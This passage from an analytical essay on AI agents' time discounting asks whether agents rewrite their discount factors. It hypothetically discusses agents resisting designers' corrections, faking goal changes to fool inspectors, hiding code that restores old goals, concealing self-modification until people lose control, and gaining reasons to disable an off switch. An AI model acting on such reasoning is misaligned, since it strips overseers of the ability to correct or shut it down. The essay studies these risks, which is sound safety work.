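| Realistic | 1 | 0.61 | Keeps 0.9 |
| Ignorant | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic | 1 | 4.09 | Switches |

The hedonistic agent picks whichever discount gives its prospects the highest average. It wouldn't stop at 0.99, since its average keeps rising towards 5 as γ approaches 1. But if it could get 5 units now and nothing afterwards, its average would be 5(1 − γ), and it would become less patient by setting γ to 0.

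The LessWrong commenter who expected a competent AGI to remove its discount would be right about an agent like this in a world with plans like L. It's debatable whether such an agent has a discount in its goal. Miller and colleagues discuss an AI that tampers with an internal counter of its own success. They say its designers were wrong about its goal, which was to have a high number in the counter. By the same reasoning, a hedonistic agent wants a high average, and γ is only a setting in the calculation. Designers could still build such an agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to optimise their momentary utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

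The ignorant agent could give up its discount for little or no benefit, because it expects to follow S whatever its γ is and so sees no harm in changing γ to 0.99. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, because it shows only that one of the best policies never modifies itself. The tie-breaking rule then makes the agent pick that policy.

Their own theorem doesn't depend on the rule. Every program a realistic agent installs will act optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches, however the agent breaks ties. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. It could even change γ slightly. If it will never face any choice except the one between S and L, a γ of 0.92 leads to the same actions as 0.9, so it might switch to 0.92 without affecting the behaviour the designers wanted.

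The switch to 0.92 is no longer harmless if someone might later offer to buy the agent's discount. At γ = 0.92, S is worth only about 0.7 units more than L, so the agent's later self would accept far less than the 3.9 units that the change loses when valued at the original γ of 0.9. A realistic agent that expected such an offer would keep γ at 0.9.

### The price of a discount

If someone offers the agent $P$ units now to raise γ to 0.99, it compares $P$ + 6.1 with the 10 it would get from S, so it accepts any payment above about 3.9. Omohundro describes a sale of this kind, in which a system that has become very poor takes money to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products.

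There could easily be a buyer. Suppose a company owns whatever the agent produces and discounts at γ = 0.99. The change from S to L is worth about 309 units to the company, and the agent loses only 3.9 by it, so they could agree on a wide range of prices. Buying the opposite change would cost much more, because an agent with γ = 0.99 wouldn't accept less than about 309 units to become impatient.

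The compensation has to come soon and in a form that the agent values. Compensation that arrives in ten steps has to exceed 11.2 units, because the agent gives it only 0.35 of its full weight. Even immediate money may not work, because if the agent can't spend it before the change, its more patient later self will probably invest it in something like L.

This is consistent with Hibbard's proposition, which assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. A buyer who inspects γ before paying violates that assumption. Miller and colleagues ask why an agent wouldn't keep its utility function and just adopt whatever behaviour does best by it. They answer that changing the utility function can itself be part of the best behaviour, because other agents respond to the change. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot you and destroy everything you value unless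 you change what you value.

They expect an AGI to change its utility function mostly when it would do better by the old one, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change. An AGI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to sell. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an early version of this exception, in which an agent gives itself a desire for costly revenge and reveals it in order to deter attackers. (Omohundro's other exceptions are a utility function that refers to its own contents and one so large that storing it is a burden. A discount factor is a single number, so the burden of storing it is negligible.)

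An operator can use a threat instead of a payment, but an impatient agent is harder to coerce with a distant threat than with an immediate one. Suppose the operator will shut the agent down at the next step unless it accepts γ = 0.99 immediately. The agent accepts, because accepting is worth 6.1 units and refusing is worth 1. If the shutdown is eight steps away, refusing is worth 5.7 units and the agent still accepts. At nine steps, refusing is worth slightly more than 6.1, so the agent refuses and follows S until the operator shuts it down.

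An agent might also give up its discount to win someone's trust. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that promises to reward Alice for being nice to it. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI has nothing to gain by rewarding her, and if she realises this in advance, she won't be nice. A reputation for honesty can solve this problem if future dealings are valuable enough. Miller and colleagues don't discuss discounting, but γ determines how much the agent values future dealings. Suppose a partner offers a deal worth 1 unit per step for as long as both sides keep to it, and the agent could cheat once for an extra 20 units. Cheating would end the deal, and the agent would lose future income worth 9 units to it if γ = 0.9 and 99 units if γ = 0.99. A partner who could read γ would therefore accept the agent with γ = 0.99 and reject the one with γ = 0.9.

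The impatient agent could raise its γ to get the deal, which is worth 10 units by its present standard, but it would then also choose L over S wherever the choice came up. It would do better to keep γ = 0.9 and give itself a penalty of more than 11 units for cheating, which is the kind of change Miller and colleagues have in mind. The partner gets the same assurance, and the agent's other choices stay the same. So the discount may survive when other agents want a particular behaviour, because the agent can offer them a narrower change, but it is more at risk when they want patience in general.

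The agent does best if it takes the payment and only pretends to change. Miller and colleagues expect others to anticipate this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. If a buyer who detects a fake keeps the money, the agent in the example does better by faking the change than by making it whenever the chance of detection is below 3.9/$P$. At a price of 4 units, an inspection would have to catch 98% of fakes to deter it. At a price of 40, 10% would be enough. A buyer with poor inspection tools therefore has to pay far more than the minimum.

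Miller and colleagues also suggest that an AGI could really change its utility function but hide a program near its code that later restores the old one. The changed AGI would not want to be restored, so it would spend resources searching for anything its earlier self might have hidden. In the example, such a program would have to act quickly to be useful, because after five steps on L the payoff is only 15 steps away. L is then worth 10.3 units even at γ = 0.9, so the restored agent would carry on with L.

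A buyer who wants the agent to be more patient may also want other changes. After the first change, the agent will judge the next offer by its new utility function, so it could accept something terrible by the old one. Miller and colleagues give the example of a paperclip maximiser that agrees to value thumbtacks as well, in order to form an alliance, and later gives up paperclips entirely because the gain in thumbtacks makes up for it. They suggest that the original change should have included a rule against any later change that is worse by the agent's first utility function. Without such a rule, the agent has to make sure that an offer also makes up for the loss it expects from later changes. But that loss is limited. An agent with γ = 0.9 that expects 1 unit per step has only 10 units to lose, so it would accept any change in return for more than 10 units now.

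### Changes that take effect later

These prices are for changes that take effect at once. If a change takes effect $n$ steps from now, the most it can cost the agent is everything it would have earned from that point on, which is worth

$$\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.9 and $n$ = 50, this is about 0.05 units. The agent would agree to a change that left it earning nothing from step 50 onwards if it were offered any reward worth more than that. It would lose only about 0.02 units by changing from S to L. With the half-life of one day from EulersApprentice's paperclip example, an AI with a steady output would give up everything after the next 30 days for about a billionth of what it expects its whole future to be worth. This looks like a serious weakness in a discount meant to prevent slow takeovers. Someone who wanted the AI to be more patient next month could get it to agree today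 by offering it almost nothing, provided the AI could make the change binding.

The same numbers limit how much the agent will do to protect itself. Omohundro expects AIs to store their data redundantly, defend themselves against intrusion and work hard to preserve their goals. An agent with γ = 0.9 wouldn't give up more than 0.05 units now to guard against everything that might happen to its goal after step 50. If an upgrade has a 1% chance of accidentally setting γ to 0.99, the expected loss is about 0.04 units, and the agent won't give up more than that to check the upgrade. Omohundro argues that systems will deliberate carefully before modifying themselves because a mistake could ruin their entire future, but an impatient agent values that future much less and so would be less careful.

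A delayed sale gets harder to enforce as the date approaches. By step 49, the agent used up its payment long ago, and it could now lose 9 units from a change that once could have lost it at most 0.05. It will try to get out of the agreement if it can. This doesn't mean its preferences have changed, because even at the start it would have been glad to take the payment and escape the change later. The buyer has the same problem as Alice, who can't rely on a promise that the AGI will have no reason to keep. The buyer needs to install something the agent can't remove, such as a timer on hardware the agent doesn't control.

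Developers who want to adjust the discount themselves are in a similar position. According to Everitt and colleagues, one drawback of realistic agents is that they resist correction when their designers have specified the utility function wrongly. Under EulersApprentice's plan for prototypes, the AI would have a reason to resist each increase in its half-life. In the example, it would give up as much as 3.9 units to prevent an immediate change. The developers could reduce this to 0.02 by scheduling the change 50 steps ahead. The agent would still interfere if it could do so without giving anything up, and its resistance would grow as the date approached. The developers would therefore have to put the mechanism for changing the discount out of its reach from the start.

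## Discount curves that an agent would rewrite

Hibbard's proof that an agent keeps its discount only works for an exponential curve. An agent might instead give a result $t$ days away the weight 1/(1 + t), the simplest hyperbolic discount. Say that on day 30 it must choose between 100 units that day and 110 units on day 31. Today the 100 units are worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the 110 units are worth 110/32, or 3.44, so the agent wants its later self to wait. But on day 30 the 100 units are worth 100 and the 110 units only 55, so the later self takes the 100. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people make this pair of choices when the units are dollars.

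The agent's preference switches on day 21, when both options are worth 10, although it has learned nothing new and the offer is the same. An agent that discounts exponentially would compare 110γ with 100 on each of these days, so it would either plan to wait and then wait, or never plan to wait.

Today's agent therefore gains 0.21 units if it can bind its later self to wait, by a contract or by rewriting its own discount. The binding has to be strong, because on day 30 the later self would gain 45 units by escaping. Strotz (1955) opens *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which he presents as the first economic analysis of this problem, with the passage from the *Odyssey* where Odysseus asks his crew to tighten his ropes if he begs for release. His everyday examples of such binding include savings clubs that pay poor interest. He also took his own nine-month salary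 in twelve monthly payments, although he had a use for the interest.

### Which discounts are time-consistent

Strotz distinguishes a sliding discount, which depends on how far away a date is, from one that depends on the calendar date itself. A person might look forward to champagne on 26 September more as the date approaches, or might value it because that day is their birthday. Strotz proved that an exponential discount is the only sliding discount under which people always stick to their plans.

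Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents that may use a fresh list of weights at every step. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent gives, at step $k$, to a reward at step $t$. The discount is time-consistent exactly when, for every $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

Each later list of weights must be the original list multiplied by a constant. This is sufficient because only the ratios between weights affect the agent's choices.

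To show that it is also necessary, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, construct a choice on which the agent's selves disagree. Suppose the list at step $k$ isn't a multiple of the original. Leaving aside weights of zero, which need a separate argument, there must then be two dates $t_1 < t_2$ for which the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one has changed:

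$$a = \frac{d^1_{t_2}}{d^1_{t_1}} \;\ne\; b = \frac{d^k_{t_2}}{d^k_{t_1}}$$

An agent choosing between a reward of $r$ at $t_1$ and a reward of 1 at $t_2$ prefers the early reward if $r$ is greater than the ratio it is using. If $r$ is between $a$ and $b$, the agent plans one choice at the start and makes the other at step $k$, so its discount isn't time-consistent. In the example, the ratio is 31/32, or about 0.97, when judged today and 0.5 when judged on day 30. For the choice between 100 and 110, $r$ is 100/110, or about 0.91, which lies between the two ratios.

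Strotz's result follows quickly. Under a sliding discount, let $D(n)$ be the weight at a delay of $n$ steps, with $D(0) = 1$. A reward that is $n$ steps away now will be $n - 1$ steps away at the next step. The next list is a multiple of the present one only if

$$D(n-1) = \alpha D(n) \quad \text{for every } n \ge 1$$

So the weight shrinks by the same factor at every step, which gives $D(n) = \gamma^n$ with γ = 1/α.

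An anchored discount can have any shape, because if the agent uses the same list throughout its life, then $\alpha_k$ = 1 at every step and the condition holds. Some theories of general-purpose learning agents use anchored discounts. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the reward at step $k$ has the weight $\gamma_k$ regardless of the current step. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to anchored lists of weights that fall faster than an exponential.

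### What the agent turns itself into

One might expect a hyperbolic agent to cure its inconsistency by dropping the discount or making it exponential. But the agent judges a rewrite by today's weights, so it does best if its later selves use exactly those weights. It therefore keeps the curve and anchors it to the date of the rewrite. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, write out the new utility function for an AGI that starts with 1/(1 + t):

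$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+t+m}\, U(r_t)$$

Here $U(r_t)$ is the utility of the resources it consumes $t$ periods from now, and $m$ is the number of periods since the rewrite.

If each period is a day, the rewrite changes nothing at first, because $m$ = 0. A year later, the present day has a weight of 1/366 and the next day 1/367, so the agent discounts the next day by about 0.3%, rather than the 50% it would without the rewrite. The anchored agent's half-life is always $m + 1$ days, so it grows from one day at the rewrite to about ten years a decade later, making the agent patient even if its designers chose the curve to keep it short-sighted.

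Suppose the agent can give up 10 units on any day to receive 15 the next day. While its discount curve slides, it values the 15 units at 7.5 and refuses. Two days after it anchors the curve, it values them at 11.25 and accepts. Designers who had watched it refuse this trade every day for months could infer little from that about how the rewritten agent would behave.

(A hyperbolic curve is a poor choice for restraint even if the agent leaves it alone. EulersApprentice's half-year takeover would yield 10³⁰ times ordinary production, and dividing that by 183 hardly matters. The rewrite makes a difference for more modest prizes.)

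Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers anchored curves with growing patience good for a learning agent. If the weight at step $k$ is 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight always lies in the next $k$ steps, so an agent that is 1,000 steps old looks about 1,000 steps ahead. The designer doesn't have to guess how much foresight the agent's tasks will need. Hutter adds that people aged $k$ years don't usually plan more than about $k$ years ahead.

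Anchoring a constant horizon has the opposite effect:

| Discount before the rewrite | Discount after the rewrite | How patience then changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | No reason to rewrite | Stays the same |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | 1/(1 + t + m) | Half-life grows by one day per day |
| Constant horizon of $H$ steps | Fixed lifetime of $H$ steps | Horizon shrinks to nothing |

An agent with a constant horizon of 50 steps would value nothing that happened more than 50 steps after the rewrite. This wouldn't make it safe, because the program would still be running and, with every action valued at zero, its behaviour would depend on how it broke ties. Before then, the agent would also have had no reason to leave things in good order for later.

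An agent with a one-step horizon is an exception, because it gives its later selves no weight and so gains nothing by rewriting them. It is still time-inconsistent under the theorem, since at each step it cares about a reward to which it previously gave no weight. BoMAI is in the same position between episodes. During an episode, its cut-off stays fixed at the end of that episode, and it is indifferent to what it will want in the next one.

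The other agents need to rewrite their discount only once. An anchored discount is time-consistent, so after the rewrite the agent has the same reason to protect it as an exponential agent has to protect γ. It would also have to protect its clock, because if someone reset $m$ to zero, the agent in Miller and Yampolskiy's formula would become as impatient as it was on the day of the rewrite.

### Agents that cannot bind themselves

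If designers prevent the rewrite, the agent will still change its plans over time. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate the harm with the stopping problem described earlier, where the single reward grows the longer the agent waits. An agent with a constant horizon of two steps counts only the present step and the next. It can get 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to stop then. At the next step it can get 2/3 now or 3/4 one step later, so it waits again. It postpones forever and earns nothing. If it could keep its horizon fixed on the first two steps, it would stop at the second and collect 2/3.

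Many game-playing programs also have a constant horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because most strategic games don't reward delay in this way. They also prove that the loss from changing one's mind is at most the sum of the differences between successive lists of weights, plus an arbitrarily small remainder. Rounding errors in an exponential discount therefore do little harm, and neither does cutting it off at a large enough depth. For γ = 0.9 and a cut-off of 44 steps, the bound is about 1% of the largest possible total, so such an agent would gain little by rewriting itself.

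Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, looked for such procrastination in a simulation. At each step their agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. At one of the eleven hyperbolic settings they tried, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and start towards the 1,000 at the next step. It did this for 200 steps and collected 792 units of the 33,000 available. Its behaviour was consistent at the other settings, so an inconsistent discount doesn't always lead to inconsistent choices.

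They also ran an agent with the anchored weights $t^{-1.01}$. It took the small reward for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the large one, and they detected no inconsistency. These runs illustrate the two patterns well, but they are weak evidence about when the patterns occur. According to the published formulas, both agents should have preferred to set off for the reward of 1,000 immediately, so details of the simulation may have affected the results.

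An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can do better than this, even if it can't bind itself. Lattimore and Hutter treat it as a series of players, one for each step, who each choose a single action and judge the whole outcome by their own weights. In their example, the player at step 1 gives the first three rewards weights of 2, 1 and 2. The player at step 2 gives the second and third rewards weights of 3 and 1. There are three possible outcomes:

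| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the player at step 1 | Value to the player at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The player at step 1 would prefer the outcome worth 9, which requires taking 1 unit now and leaving the rest to the player at step 2. But that player would take the 3 units at once, and the outcome would be worth only 5 to the player at step 1. The player at step 1 should therefore take the 4 units and get a value of 8. An agent that naively trusted its plan would get only 5. Being able to bind itself would raise the value by 1 for an agent that already plans around its later selves, and by 4 for a naive one.

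Strotz calls this approach consistent planning. The agent chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always at least one policy that no player wants to depart from when its turn comes, given what the others will do. There can be several such policies. In the stopping problem, the two-step agent might plan to stop at any odd-numbered step, which gets it 1/2, or at any even-numbered step, which gets it 2/3. Both are better than waiting forever, but Lattimore and Hutter see the ambiguity as another reason to use time-consistent discounts.

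The same game arises when γ changes on a schedule. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents that discount exponentially at every step but may use a different γ at each one. If developers lengthened a prototype's discount half-life in stages, as EulersApprentice proposed, the prototype would be such an agent.

### Would a rational AI be time-consistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy warn against assuming that a sufficiently rational AI would never have such a discount. In economics, an agent is rational if its preferences are complete, transitive and reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself) and it takes the action it most prefers. These conditions apply to an agent's preferences at one time, so they don't require its preferences on Monday to agree with its preferences on Tuesday, any more than they require two people to agree. Samuelson himself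 stressed that the assumptions behind the exponential curve were arbitrary.

Miller and Yampolskiy think that a utility function that emerged unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. One copied from people might be too. Their reasoning seems right for sliding discounts, but an emergent goal need not contain one. For example, the goal of keeping a bridge standing until 2100 has no sliding discount and is time-consistent.

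They do expect an inconsistent AGI to want to change, because its later selves are in effect other agents whose behaviour it can influence by rewriting its utility function. It also can't approve of their different priorities, they argue, because if it did, those priorities would already be its own. Still, they give six reasons why it might not rewrite itself, at least at first:

- Its designers may have made the change impossible.
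- It may dislike changing its utility function, or be unable to remove a conflict between its goals without giving one of them up.
- It may have other ways to control its later self, such as reducing that self's intelligence or information.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until people can no longer control it.
- It may have something more urgent to do, such as capturing resources that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach.
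- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time, because clocks run differently at high speeds and near black holes.

Most of these reasons shouldn't reassure designers much. Secrecy and urgency only postpone the rewrite, and an AGI that controls its later self by other means gets much the same result as it would from a rewrite. The problem with clocks seems remote for an AI that stays on Earth, though it could matter for one that sends a copy of itself to another star. Designers can arrange only the first reason themselves.

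The agent's impatience could also delay the rewrite. Suppose the agent in the opening example loses 0.1 units on the day it binds itself to wait for the 110 units. Judged today, the benefit of binding itself is 0.21 units whether it acts today or tomorrow, but the loss is 0.1 units if it acts today and only 0.05 if it acts tomorrow. So it plans to act tomorrow, and the next day it makes the same plan again. By day 20 the benefit is only 0.08 units, which is less than the loss from acting that day, and on day 21 the benefit vanishes. A naive agent, which believes its own plans, never binds itself, while a more sophisticated agent foresees the delays and binds itself on day 19, the last day on which the benefit exceeds the loss. A small loss may therefore prevent a naive agent from rewriting an inconsistent discount, but only delay a more sophisticated one.

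Miller and Yampolskiy advise designers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one. Time consistency rules out every sliding discount except the exponential but allows any anchored discount.

### Time travel

Anchored discounts have their own problem, which is that they can lead an AI to pursue time travel. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Stuart Armstrong considers an AI with a discount rate of 10% a year that thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible. After about 70 years, results count for roughly 0.1% as much as they did at the start. If the discount is anchored to the starting date, the AI can then expect more utility from searching for a way back to that date than from anything it could do in the present. Its earlier self would also have wanted it to search, so its preferences haven't changed. If the weights also keep rising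 for dates before the start, the AI should begin searching at once, even if its chance of affecting the Big Bang is tiny.

An agent that discounts exponentially normally makes the same decisions whether its discount is sliding or anchored. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem compares the weights only from the present step onwards, because in their setting an action can't affect earlier rewards. Time travel would make the earlier weights matter. An agent whose sliding discount gives past dates no weight would not care about them, but an anchored exponential discount gives each past year more weight than the year after it.

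One commenter objected that 0.1% was too high a probability for time travel by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong replied that exponential discounting eventually offsets most low probabilities. At a discount rate of 10% a year, offsetting another hundred orders of magnitude takes about 2,200 years. At 90% a second, it takes 100 seconds, and offsetting the original 0.1% takes three. Another commenter pointed out that the relevant probability is the chance that searching now leads to a discovery, rather than the chance that time travel is possible. This is correct, but if searching helps at all, it only postpones the problem.

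Armstrong would prefer to avoid discounting and let facts such as expected future wealth produce similar effects. For designs that need discounting as a practical tool, Armstrong proposes that designers regularly cut off the AI's utility function at the present moment. Past dates would then get a weight of zero, or weights that decrease further into the past, just as they decrease further into the future. The designers would give the AI enough utility to make up for what it lost through the change, so that it had no reason to resist.

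The compensation can be small if the designers start early. Suppose the AI produces 1 unit a year, and a successful trip to year 0 would let it produce another unit in every year from then on. In year 100, carrying on as usual is worth 10 units to it, while a 0.1% chance of the trip is worth about 376. The designers would have to offer 366 units to make the cut then. If they make the cut every year from the start, the AI loses only the chance that its later self will come back to the present year, which is worth at most 0.01 units.

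However, regular cuts turn the anchored discount back into a sliding one, which brings back the disagreement between the AI's selves. Today's AI would still like help from the future, but next year's AI will give today no weight, so today's AI has a reason to build something that keeps today's weights. Armstrong acknowledges that the AI could create subagents to research time travel and return to the present with extra resources.

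Armstrong's remedy is an upper limit on utility at any given moment. If the AI normally gets 1 unit a year and the limit is 2, a successful subagent could add at most 10 units in present value. A 0.1% chance of that is worth 0.01 units, so the AI would build the subagent only if doing so reduced its utility by less than that. Armstrong suggests relaxing the limit for later dates to give the AI more freedom, but that would also raise the amount a subagent could add.

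The cuts also leave the AI with an ordinary reason to travel through time. A commenter observed that an AI that only wants as much money as possible next year might still do best by taking its savings far into the past and investing them. At 5% interest, 1 unit grows to about 17,000 over 200 years, so a 0.1% chance of making the trip would be worth about 17 units, even to an AI that had never discounted anything.

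## Discounts that are not part of the agent's goal

An agent protects a discount in its goal because it judges every change to itself by that discount. But designers can choose a discount for reasons unrelated to what the agent should value. They might choose γ = 0.9 because there is a 10% chance at each step that someone will switch the agent off, or because its planner can't search very far ahead. The discount is then an estimate or a shortcut, and the agent may find a better one.

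Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction for people in *Against Discount Rates*. He rejects a discount rate in pure preferences. A 5% rate would make a poor family's clean water in 2008 inherently 5% more important than a similar family's in 2009, which he likens to racial discrimination. But he accepts what he calls a pseudo-discount rate, which comes from inflation, other investments one could have made, or catastrophes that might happen first.

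### Discounts that stand for risk

A constant risk of losing a result works like an exponential discount, as with the disease in the orchard. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen when a flock of crows may eat them first. The bird should discount the fruit even if it doesn't care when it eats.

An agent that might be shut down is in the same position. Suppose it gets 1 unit at every step while it is running, cares about every step equally, and has a 10% chance of being shut down before each following step. It expects 10 units in total. If it learns that the chance is really 1%, it expects 100 units and plans from then on as an agent with γ = 0.99 would.

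The agent can also lower the risk itself. An agent that simply prefers early results, and faces no risk, weighs the future in the same way but has nothing to fix. If it does face a risk, it gains by lowering it, but much less than a patient agent does:

| Discount factor in the goal | Expected value at 10% risk per step | Expected value at 1% risk per step | Steps it would work for nothing to get from 10% to 1% |
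|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 14 |
| 1 (no discount) | 10 | 100 | 21 |

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, likewise multiplies the agent's discount factor by its chance of surviving each step and finds that far-sighted agents have more to gain by removing the threat of shutdown. A threat of shutdown is therefore a poor substitute for a short horizon, because it makes the agent hurry but also gives it a reason to disable the off switch.

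The agent may not know its risk of shutdown. Suppose it starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1% per step. Its estimate for the first step is 5.5%. If it is still running after 20 steps, the 10% figure has become unlikely and the estimate falls to about 2.2%. After 50 steps it is 1.1%. Looking ahead from the start, the agent therefore discounts steeply over the first few steps and gently over later ones. A known, constant risk would produce an exponential curve instead. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) shows that uncertainty about the risk can explain why people appear to discount hyperbolically.

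An agent with an ordinary hyperbolic discount would want to rewrite it, but this one wouldn't. Let $S(t)$ be the chance, judged at the start, that it is still running at step $t$. At step $k$, having survived that long, it gives step $t$ the weight

$$\frac{S(t)}{S(k)}$$

This is its original weight for that step multiplied by a number that is the same for every $t$, which is what Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for time consistency. Halevy (2005) proves more generally, in *Diminishing Impatience*, that whatever the pattern of the risk, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent exactly when any discount it has apart from the risk is exponential.

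Dasgupta and Maskin point out that such an agent becomes more patient as time passes. In their example, a person decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on April 1, because by April 15 it would take eight hours. As April 1 approaches, many people want to put it off. But someone who discounted only because the task might disappear (if Congress repealed the tax laws, for example) would become more determined to do it on April 1, because a task that has lasted this long is less likely to disappear in the next two weeks.

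An AI that faces an unknown risk of shutdown would likewise become more patient each day it was not shut down. The developers could slow this change by letting the AI see them shut down other systems. The risk could also grow with the AI's age, since developers are more likely to retire an old model than a new one. Halevy shows that although people's risk of dying rises after childhood, what they learn by surviving can still outweigh that rise.

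### A dispute over where to put uncertainty

Two LessWrong commenters argued about whether uncertainty belongs in an agent's utility function. One of them, whom the other calls Tim, thought an agent should work out its discounting as circumstances change. How much it should care about the future depends on whether it will be there to enjoy the results, how well it can predict them, and how much it can influence them. Tim expected an agent with all this written into its utility function to be inflexible and slow to improve. A machine that doesn't age and rarely breaks would have few of these reasons to discount. It might still be hit by a large object from space, but that risk also varies over time, so Tim would leave the agent to calculate it.

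A fixed discount factor used to account for risk can make an agent prefer the worse option when its options carry different risks. Suppose one job pays 2 units per step with a 20% chance per step of destroying the agent, and another pays 1 unit with a 5% chance. An agent that calculates these risks expects a total of 10 units from the dangerous job and 20 from the safer one. If its designers instead left the risks out of its model and set γ = 0.9 to cover risk in general, it would value the dangerous job at 20 and the safer one at 10.

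Tim's opponent agreed that nobody should treat a risk of death as a basic preference if the agent's decisions affect that risk, and denied ever wanting to put such considerations into the utility function. They disagreed about whether any discount remains once those considerations are removed. The opponent thought one could, because an agent has to care about the future to some degree before it can decide how to act on it. Tim accepted that an agent can have any utility function, including one with a discount, but compared building a human discount into a machine to giving the machine one's own hangover.

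The opponent's main example is an agent that plays go in a coffee shop forever, gaining 1 unit for each win and losing 1 for each defeat. If it plays slowly, a game takes an hour and it wins 70% of the time. If it plays quickly, it fits three games into an hour and wins 60% of them. Quick play earns 0.6 units an hour and slow play 0.4, so the agent should play quickly. But the local professional offers lessons. For a week of lessons, the agent pays 50 units and doesn't play, and the lessons turn 1% of its losses into wins.

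If the player would otherwise play around the clock, they give up about 151 units by taking the first week of lessons and gain about 4 more units a week from then on. Without a discount, 4 units a week forever is worth more than any one-off loss. The same is true of the slightly smaller gain from the next week's lessons, so the player keeps taking lessons and never plays again. The opponent concluded that a discount is the obvious solution.

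The opponent also mentioned that a 5% chance of death each year has the same mathematical effect as a discount. With that risk, the first week of lessons is well worth taking because it brings in about 4,000 units over the player's expected lifetime, but after about four years of lessons, another week isn't worth it. The player can therefore avoid the problem without preferring early wins. This works only while the risk remains, so a machine that made itself nearly immortal would have the problem again.

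The opponent then tried a different kind of uncertainty. The player has a minor stroke about every six months, which turns 5% of its wins into losses, and a breakthrough about once a year, which turns 10% of its losses into wins. These numbers justify discounting, although the opponent had guessed, without doing the calculation, that they wouldn't. The player's expected win rate drifts towards 50%, where it breaks even, so its expected winnings per game and any improvement from lessons both shrink by nearly a fifth each year. A fixed prize that someone has promised to pay in ten years doesn't shrink. This supports Tim's view that the agent should do the calculation for each case, since no single γ is right for both the prize and the lessons.

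Tim also proposed a way to tell the two sorts of discount apart. If an agent's discounting changes when its risk of death changes, Tim would take that as evidence that the discount isn't part of its basic preferences. One reply was that the test only shows whether the agent is rational, because a rational agent responds to risk even if it also has a basic discount. Tim then suggested working out the discount curve that the risks alone would produce and looking for deviations from it.

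The refined test should work if the observer knows what risk the agent expects. Otherwise, as Halevy explains, the observer sees only the combined effect of risk and preference. Suppose an AI's choices in a simulation fit a discount factor of 0.855 per step when it expects a 10% risk of shutdown per step, and 0.9405 when it expects a 1% risk. Dividing each factor by the AI's expected chance of survival (0.9 and 0.99) gives 0.95 both times, so the AI discounts by 5% per step for reasons other than the risk of shutdown.

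### A discounting planner with an undiscounted goal

A planner can discount even when the agent's environment is perfectly safe. The orchard system does this if γ = 0.9 is in its planner and not in its goal. If the orchard lasts 50 years, replanting the field produces 760 more crates, but the planner scores it as a loss of about 15, so the system keeps the old trees.

Now suppose the system can rewrite its planner to use γ = 1, which would lead it to replant. Whether it makes this change depends on which part of the system decides.

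If the planner scores rewriting itself like any other action, the discount stays. The planner predicts that the rewrite will lead to replanting, scores it at −15, and rejects it. The program contains the undiscounted goal but never uses it alone to make a decision, so the system behaves exactly as if the discount were part of its goal.

If a separate component scores changes to the program by the total number of crates, it will remove the discount. It calculates a gain of 760 crates and installs the new planner. The comparison with akrasia fits this system well, because its impatient planner usually overrides its considered view. Unlike a person, though, the system can delete its impatience. TheWakalix, who answered the akrasia comparison on LessWrong, expected an AGI to remove its discount if the designers added it badly, and this system clearly does so.

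The change is also hard to reverse. Once the planner uses γ = 1, it scores a return to γ = 0.9 as a loss of 760 crates, so both parts of the system would reject it. A system that normally makes every decision with its discounting planner could therefore lose its discount permanently through one undiscounted review. Designers might allow such a review without noticing, for example by letting the system write its own next version and choose among the candidates according to how many crates each produces in a 50-year simulation.

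A reviewing component that doesn't discount might keep the planner's discount at first, because the designers may have had a good reason for it. A planner with γ = 1 might spend most of its computing time on harvests decades away that it can't predict, and miss the pests that are eating this year's fruit. The reviewing component would then keep γ = 0.9, because it leads to more crates of fruit, and raise γ when the system had better forecasts or a faster computer.

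Tim made a similar point about chess programs. Weak ones fall for sacrifices because they search only a small part of the tree of possible moves and evaluate positions crudely. Stronger programs look further ahead, and Tim expected agents in general to become more concerned with the future as they gained abilities and resources. This is the opposite of what designers want if they are using a discount to restrain an AI, because a discount in the planner would weaken as the AI became more capable.

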